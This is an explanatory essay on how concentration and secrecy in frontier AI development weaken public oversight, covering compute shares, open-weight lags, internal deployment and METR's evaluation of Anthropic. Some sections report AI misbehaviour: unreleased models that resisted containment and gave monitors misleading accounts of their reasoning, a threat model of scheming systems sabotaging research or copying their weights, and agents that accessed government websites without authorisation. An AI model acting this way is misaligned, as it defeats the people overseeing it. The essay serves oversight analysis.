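# Concentration and secrecy in advanced AI development: the governance risk and how policy documents have treated it

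## What does it mean for advanced AI to be concentrated and secret?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a contract or solving a mathematics problem. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can train them. The staff of these frontier developers use new models before customers can, and the companies never release some of the models they train. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this concentration and secrecy make AI harder for public institutions to govern, and about whether spreading the capability more widely would help or make matters worse. Part of the disagreement arises because "concentrated" can describe several situations.

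### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers (called weights, or parameters) to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Software sets these weights during training by repeatedly comparing the network's output with examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Workers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, developers train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs shaping. In post-training, developers give the model further examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program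 verifies as correct, such as the answer to a sum. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web search and a chat window, deploy it, and continue to update it.

All of this takes computing power, data, specialised staff and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is roughly the cost of the final training run alone. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. Final training runs also made up a small share of this spending at two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets,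 about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, though both estimates have wide error bars.

Budgets have grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI. The 2026 figure covers running models for customers as well as making them. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion before it opens.

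Much of this money is a fixed cost, which a company must find before the first customer pays. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that such costs favour firms that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce chips years ahead, and that this advantage compounds. More computing power makes better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. There may be a second feedback loop, because the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists access to frontier models as an increasingly important ingredient in producing the next generation of them. Automated AI research, the use of AI models to design and train better models, would strengthen this loop, and a company that kept its best model to itself would be the only one able to use that model to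 build the next.

Followers have an advantage because copying costs less than exploring. Once a leader has shown what works, a rival can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in a distillation campaign. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that copies should need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself put a follower ahead of the leader, and a rival cannot distil a model whose outputs it never sees. High costs therefore explain why few companies are at the front much better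 than they explain how long a lead lasts.

### Market share, capability and knowledge

Someone who calls AI "concentrated" may mean that a few companies make most of the sales, that a few have the best technology, or that only a few know what the technology can do. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose, for example, that a country has three AI firms called Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Alder has 80% of the customers. Its model is ordinary, and officials have tested every system it owns. Customers stay because moving their files and retraining their staff would cost too much.

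Birch has few customers, but it has built a far better model than the other two can make. It has given government testers the model, the test results and a list of everything Birch's staff do with the model.

Cedar sells very little and has nothing remarkable in its laboratory. Nobody outside Cedar knows this, because the firm publishes nothing and admits no inspectors.

Competition authorities routinely deal with positions like Alder's. Birch's position is an example of capability concentration, in which few organisations can build or use the most capable AI. Breaking up Alder would not change that. Cedar's case involves an information asymmetry, because the developer knows facts about its systems that regulators and the public cannot find out for themselves. As long as Cedar stays closed, officials also cannot be certain that Birch leads. The same problem applies to the real evidence, since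 ranking developers by their released models leaves out any models they have not released.

People worry about a firm that combines Birch's lead with Cedar's secrecy. Such a firm might have no sales, so an authority that looked only at market share would see no problem.

No real developer is as closed as Cedar, and the law now requires some disclosures. Even so, the United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, and that the companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety.

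### From training to internal use to release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The common definition, from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), covers only systems that are exclusively for the developer. The wider definition is more useful here because companies keep using models after releasing them, and the internal version may differ from the one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, which developers use for research. Unlike a customer's chatbot, internal systems may also have permission to change the company's experimental code or launch training runs.

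A company can start using a model before its training ends. Engineers save snapshots, copies of the model's weights at a given moment, which staff can try immediately. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in late-stage training, and more of its staff used the snapshots over time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects this and similar cases from the companies' own documents. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Before release, a company can test the model, add safeguards and decide whether to sell it, while already using it in its research, legal or personnel department.

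A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As Pistillo points out, a developer can also keep a model to itself for as long as the model exists.

At any moment, there is likely to be an internal–external gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model it has released. Some gap is unavoidable and even desirable because models need testing before release. A gap of a year, during which the hidden model helps build its successor, would be more concerning than a gap of a few weeks, which is no sign of concealment. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but it also notes that policymakers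 and the public know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those used internally.

### Governance risk and private governance

Governance risk is the risk that public institutions cannot see, judge, correct or resist what developers do with AI. These are separate failures. A ministry may not know that a model exists. If it does know, it may lack the engineers to tell whether the model is dangerous. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry that judges a model dangerous may have no legal power to make the company change it. Even if it has that power, it may be unable to use it because the company, or whoever controls the company's systems, is too strong.

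A related idea comes from Marciniak, who writes about human rights in the European Union. A firm exercises private governance when its contracts and technical choices settle matters of social importance that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Terms of service can decide what research a customer may do with a model, how long the firm keeps the customer's data, or when an account stops working. In law these are private decisions, but for someone who depends on the service they work much like public rules. Marciniak puts the risk to rights at its greatest when four conditions coincide:

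- the service is important for taking part in economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- the provider makes its decisions opaquely;
- no effective review of those decisions is available.

The framework is based on a narrative review of examples and does not measure how often the conditions occur together. Marciniak also distinguishes a risk to rights from a proven violation. The framework's points about opaque decisions and missing review apply to unreleased models, but its point about dependence on a service does not, because nobody outside the company depends on a model it has never released. The danger from such a model must instead come from the company's use of it, its malfunctions, or the later systems it helps to build.

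### The argument in steps

Put as plainly as possible, the concern runs as follows.

1. A few developers lead, and others cannot soon match them. This is a matter of fact and measurement: how few developers lead, and how far ahead are their unreleased models?
2. Outsiders cannot see the best systems those developers have. How far this holds depends partly on the law. What must developers now disclose about models they keep for themselves?
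3. Those systems give great power to whoever controls them, or can cause serious harm, even while they stay inside the company. The most ambitious version is about the state itself: could a leading developer, or someone who controls it, gain power over governments?
4. The existing checks on developers depend on seeing the systems. If so, there should be an answer to the question of why secrecy inside a developer weakens outside oversight.

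Public institutions would be better able to govern the most capable AI if more organisations had it or if outsiders could see it.

Concentration makes it harder for regulators to estimate what a secret model can do. If twenty developers were equally advanced, a regulator could learn roughly what one developer's hidden model can do by testing a rival's public one. When one or two companies are far ahead, there is no comparable public model to test. Releasing a model also produces evidence whether or not its developer cooperates, since users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals.

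The conclusion is a comparison, not a forecast of disaster. It also doesn't imply that more organisations should have the technology. Spreading the capability more widely might not be safer, because it might end the lead of the few but also increase the number of people able to do harm.

### The case for few developers

Many people start with the advantages of large firms, which can raise money for expensive research, run reliable services and give millions of people sophisticated tools. Marciniak criticizes the big technology companies but accepts that they have these advantages, and does not treat corporate size as wrongful in itself.

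AI may also be easier to supervise when a few labs develop it and keep their models closed. A public agency could plausibly keep staff inside each of the five labs that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* placed at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, but it could not watch everybody who downloads an open-weight model. The United Nations panel rates developers' ability to curb misuse as greatest for closed models, though "currently insufficient" even there, and as "almost none" once the weights are public. Nobody can recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them where no one is monitoring, though it also describes how open weights benefit researchers and smaller firms.

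This seems right, but it assumes that the supervisor has access to the companies. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power and medicines in the United States, where resident inspectors see a reactor's monitoring data in real time and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. Having only a few companies to supervise is a real help to an agency with rights of that sort, but makes little difference to one without them.

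Even then, a short list has a drawback, because each company on it is large. The United Nations panel names regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, as a possible effect of concentrated AI capacity. George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, is blunter in the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. He says that big corporations influence politics and that governments have less power than people suppose. This is one politician's testimony, not a measurement, but if he is right, the agency with staff in all five labs could still find it hard to act on what they report.

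## How few developers lead, and how far ahead are their unreleased models?

The concern assumes that a few developers lead and that others cannot soon match them. The number of suppliers seems to contradict this. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in and produce text grew from 22 to 453, and the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%.

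### Why many suppliers can coexist with few leaders

OECD economists found that the number of developers offering the cheapest model at some level of quality rose from two to eight over three years, and that a developer stayed in that group for only a few months. They used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices. They measured quality with a weighted index of common benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and price by what customers pay per token (a word or piece of a word) to use the model over the internet. Each month, they identified the cheapest model at each level of quality and called the line through these models the AI Economic Frontier.

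The same brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a handful of firms dominate it. Both findings can be true because a developer reaches the line by being the cheapest at some level of quality, which may be well below the best. The eight developers on the line may therefore not all be able to build the most capable models. The data also leave out unreleased models.

Many people still pay for the most intelligent model available, according to the newsletter Interconnects, but a job becomes far cheaper once an open-weight model can do it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, gives some prices for hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from about five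 months later, cost $0.28. A customer who needs only those tasks has little reason to pay for the leading model, but one with a harder task may have no alternative. According to Interconnects, there are four substantial sellers of closed models, while the field of open models is crowded.

Falling prices per token can be misleading too. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots, and the OECD warns that this may raise the total cost of using AI. Heavy use favours those with a lot of computing power.

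### Who has the computing power?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures are approximate because the data leave out some owners.

Chip ownership doesn't show how many chips each developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta devote only part of what they own to frontier models. Epoch AI therefore estimated use separately, mainly from the electrical capacity and spending that companies had disclosed. It expressed these estimates in units of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

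| Developer | Use in December 2025 (thousands of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 4% |

The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's rough figure for the chips in operation worldwide (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The five developers together used about 38% of these chips. This figure is based on the assumption that chips start work three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total drops to 12 million and the developers' share rises to about half.

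So a large part of the world's AI chips was doing other work, such as choosing advertisements and videos or running less advanced models, which leaves the leaders room to expand. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the total and grow a third faster than everyone else, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling.

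This comparison omits Chinese developers because its dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so far covers only the largest American ones. China's domestic supply of AI chips is small. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies also obtain foreign chips, some of them probably by smuggling.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to who has the best model. Meta had almost as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cautions that the five developers with the most computing power are not necessarily the five best. Our World in Data reports that the seven models with the highest estimated training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so Anthropic's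 absence from the top seven may mean only that nobody could estimate its models' training computation.

### How far behind are the followers?

Tests of the models themselves provide more direct evidence. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, these tests also give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

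Other measurements give longer lags. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of one OpenAI had released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

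The lag in hacking skill may have narrowed. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag was longer on the networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI did not try to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April. Also in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest leaders. By October, the best open-weight model for hacking was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

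Much of the disagreement between these figures comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training it on web pages that contain the answers. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test written by CAISI. Easy tests also hide differences. On three school mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 and the closed models in CAISI's comparison all scored 95% or more.

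Some evidence suggests a much smaller lead. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, a score of 55 in October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

A less convincing figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index. Citing the index, The Next Web (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points in March. On Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. The percentage seems to come from dividing the difference by the total score, which means little because these scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. The 39-point difference means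 that users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. That is close, but a vote on a chat reply is a weak test of whether a model can carry out a long piece of research.

Followers therefore match most released models within about half a year, sooner on familiar tasks and later on hard, unfamiliar ones. The first premise holds only in a limited form. A few developers stay ahead by continuing to improve their models, but no released model keeps its advantage for long.

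### What outsiders know about unreleased models

All of these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The strongest public evidence that leading developers have advanced unreleased models comes from mathematics. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), an Axios article, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Proofs are unusually good evidence because mathematicians can check them without trusting the company, but they are a poor guide to how far unreleased models are ahead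 of released ones. To measure that gap, outsiders would have to give a released model the same problems, computing power and human help.

Mills's article of 24 November 2026 is mainly about safety. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources said that staff found the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced models concealed their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. Some employees think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, perhaps with outside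 access through products for particular fields. If a company did that, the gap between its internal and public models would no longer be just a delay before release.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson gave a figure for the gap. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models.

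Two dozen sources are much better than one, but readers cannot know who they are, which models they have used or what test results they have seen. "Far more powerful" is a judgement, and the article gives no scores. The sources' motives are also unclear. They may be frightened, or they may want their company to look formidable. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of a powerful unreleased model, though presumably not of one that nobody can control. Statements by named people support the same conclusion but are vaguer. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

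Outsiders have measured at least one model that the public could not use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its cybersecurity capabilities. The OECD objects that selective access can give favoured companies an undue advantage. CAISI tested Mythos Preview alongside released models, with the following results in per cent.

| Test | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GPT-5.5 (released) | Claude Opus 4.8 (released) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
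|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF Archive: hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

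Mythos Preview was far ahead at building attacks. On the other tests it was close to GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and on two of them it scored lower. The gap between unreleased and released models can thus be wide in one skill and absent in another, so calling an unreleased model simply "far more powerful" would be misleading. The released models in the table were also stronger than the versions customers get, because CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off.

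There is usually no public record of a model that stays inside the company. Mythos Preview is an exception, since Anthropic had announced it and let outsiders use it. Epoch AI's data list one Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and leave its capability score blank.

### How a constant delay becomes a larger gap

Nobody outside the companies knows how long they hold each model back, but simple arithmetic shows why the pace of progress matters as much as the delay. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a company always releases a model four months after its staff start using it, and that its models improve at a steady rate. Then:

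gap in capability = rate of progress × delay

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. This suggests that OpenAI's models improved by roughly 1 point a month, though each score has a margin of error of several points. At that pace, the company's staff would have a model 4 points better than the public's.

Suppose progress doubles to 2 points a month, which is about the acceleration that METR, an independent evaluator, has estimated for Anthropic. With the same four-month delay, the gap would grow to 8 points, as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap would take four months to reach that size. Two months after the change of pace, the internal model would be 6 points ahead, from two months of progress at the old rate and two at the new one.

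A regulator who asked only how long the company waits before release would get the same answer, four months, before and after the change. To keep the gap at 4 points, the company would have to cut the wait to two months, but more capable models might well need more testing. If testing extended the wait to six months, the gap would reach 12 points. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, forecasts that the real gap will grow.

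The example is simplified. Models improve in jumps, and the index measures success on tests, which may be a poor measure of how powerful or dangerous a model is. If acceleration came from a skill that the index barely covers, such as designing AI experiments, the gap in that skill could be larger or smaller than the gap in index points.

Release delays also distort the measured lead over competitors, because the same gap between released models can correspond to different gaps between unreleased ones. Suppose a follower's released models trail the leader's by three months. If the leader holds its models back for four months and the follower for one, the follower's unreleased models are 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months behind, twice the published gap. If the leader instead waits one month and the follower four, the gap between their unreleased models is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 months.

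## Why does secrecy inside a developer weaken outside oversight?

Regulators have to ask the companies for almost anything they want to know about an unreleased model. For example, if two companies' released models are three months apart, their unreleased models may be six months apart or level, and a regulator has to ask the companies which is true.

### What a release lets outsiders check

Suppose a company concludes in a safety report that its newest model cannot do AI research unaided. If customers can use the model, thousands of people will soon try it on research, including competitors with a reason to prove the company wrong. If only the company's staff can use it, the company runs the tests and chooses which results to publish and when. Officials can look for gaps in the report's reasoning, but they cannot check its conclusion against the model.

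In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, but the sample was too small and the answers too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because Opus 4.6 was by then on sale, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any key field.

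If the model had stayed inside the company, METR could have tested it only with Anthropic's permission, and the lack of public reports would have meant nothing. Even for a released model, a lack of reports is sometimes weak evidence, because most users bring everyday problems and few would think to test for a rare and dangerous skill. The lack of reports was useful evidence here because people would probably notice if a released model had automated a whole field of research.

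### Testing before release can come too late

Many companies' safety policies concentrate on tests shortly before release. In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model, by contrast, can cause harm before any customer uses it. Thieves may steal its weights, or an employee may misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging the research it is supposed to help with or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. Such behaviour could begin during training, before there is a finished model to test.

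A company that withdraws a model from its staff ends their chance to misuse it, but as long as the weights exist, thieves can still steal them.

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before many employees used it. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor internal use and publish their rules for handling models that the public cannot use. Outsiders cannot see whether a company follows such rules, so METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections. It still considered testing before release necessary because it can prevent many harms by outside users.

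The public also has an interest in knowing what AI systems will soon be able to do. METR gave the example of image generators that can make a convincing photograph of any scene. People who know that such a tool exists can be suspicious of photographs, which makes them harder to fool.

### Why a company might keep its best models

Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at the evaluator Apollo Research, argued in their 2025 primer that some advanced models might never be released. An AI company's researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. If models can do part of their work, the company furthest ahead gains the most from the feedback loop of automated AI research. It may then release less to avoid helping its competitors, and outsiders would lose sight of its models just as those models became more important.

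Developers still have a financial reason to release good models, because a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing needs customers. Long delays and restricted access therefore seem more likely than a complete end to releases, at least while sales pay for much of the research.

Stix and colleagues describe two threats. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly give its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. As the company relied on it more, the system could gain access to more computers and data without anyone noticing. The second is that the company, or people within it, could accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Inspectors who learned everything the company knew would have a good chance of discovering the second problem, but they might miss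 the first because the company would not know about it either.

The primer compares AI research with other research that can itself be dangerous, such as work on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft and new medicines. It focuses on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because the harm they cause can be fast, widespread and irreversible. Rules for such work commonly require developers to assess and reduce the risks, share safety-critical information and limit who may handle the material. The comparison supports rules that apply before a product goes on sale, but it is less helpful for deciding which AI models the rules should cover. Officials can list dangerous pathogens by name, but they may not know what a new model can do until someone has tested it.

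The authors recommend five measures, which are meant to overlap so that one can catch what another misses:

- test systems for scheming, and put controls in place, before staff use them;
- set rules for who may use the most advanced internal systems, and for what;
- create a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment;
- give selected staff and government agencies information about internal systems' capabilities, tests and safeguards;
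- prepare emergency plans together with governments.

The first three recommendations could be carried out without anyone outside the company learning anything. The fourth would help outside oversight most directly, but all four are addressed to companies, which can ignore them. The paper suggests that governments could offer something in return, such as access to energy or better security. It also acknowledges that outsiders know very little about internal deployment, and that no public evidence showed whether companies were using their internal systems carefully.

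### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free access to its models, which they used mainly to analyse data.

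METR saw much that outsiders normally cannot, including test scores for unreleased models and measurements from training. It also learned when models had become available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this date lets one place a model that was never released on the same timeline as the public ones. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to trust the company's records of what they could do.

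METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

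Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index alone therefore cannot establish that progress has doubled, and METR's conclusion also depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

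In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at the Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this reading no longer holds once unreleased internal models are included.

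METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, but was very unsure, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the guess is roughly right, the feedback loop that Stix and colleagues described has begun, with people still directing much of the work.

Raw information from inside a company can mislead, which is one reason to want a skilled evaluator inside the company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result. If the number had leaked by itself, outsiders might have thought that progress was 12 times faster too.

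### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on the removed evidence, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

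Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. A year earlier, however, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI and found the company's cuts justified on balance.

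The missing evidence would be valuable even to readers who trust METR completely. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts also covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again. The public therefore knows roughly how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October, but not much of what METR learned about whether the pace will last.

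### A report that understated the acceleration

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. Yet it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

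The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the uncut report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

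METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

This is good evidence for inviting evaluators. The public sentence in August was defensible, but readers could not tell from it alone how close the company thought it was to 2. METR could tell, and it published a correction that its host might not have welcomed. If a law had only required Anthropic to publish a risk report, the public would have received the August sentence without the correction.

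However, the correction came only when METR published on 5 November, 113 days (about 16 weeks) after 15 July. If progress really had doubled in speed, Anthropic's models improved as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in 32. An evaluator can therefore be right about July's models and still leave the public with information that is well out of date.

The arrangement also depends on the company's consent. METR took no money, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to do the same work again, which might make a less determined evaluator cautious. A developer with something serious to hide could invite nobody. METR's findings about Anthropic deserve somewhat more trust than the company's own account, but they provide no information about a developer that has kept evaluators out.

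### When the developer does not know either

An invited evaluator mostly learns what the company knows, and sometimes the company knows too little. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used US government websites in unauthorised ways without the company's knowledge (Elliott and Huo, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had taken publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached private data or changed anything.

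OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the disclosure to a review of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. Pre-release tests would therefore have come too late to prevent such activity, as METR had warned in 2025.

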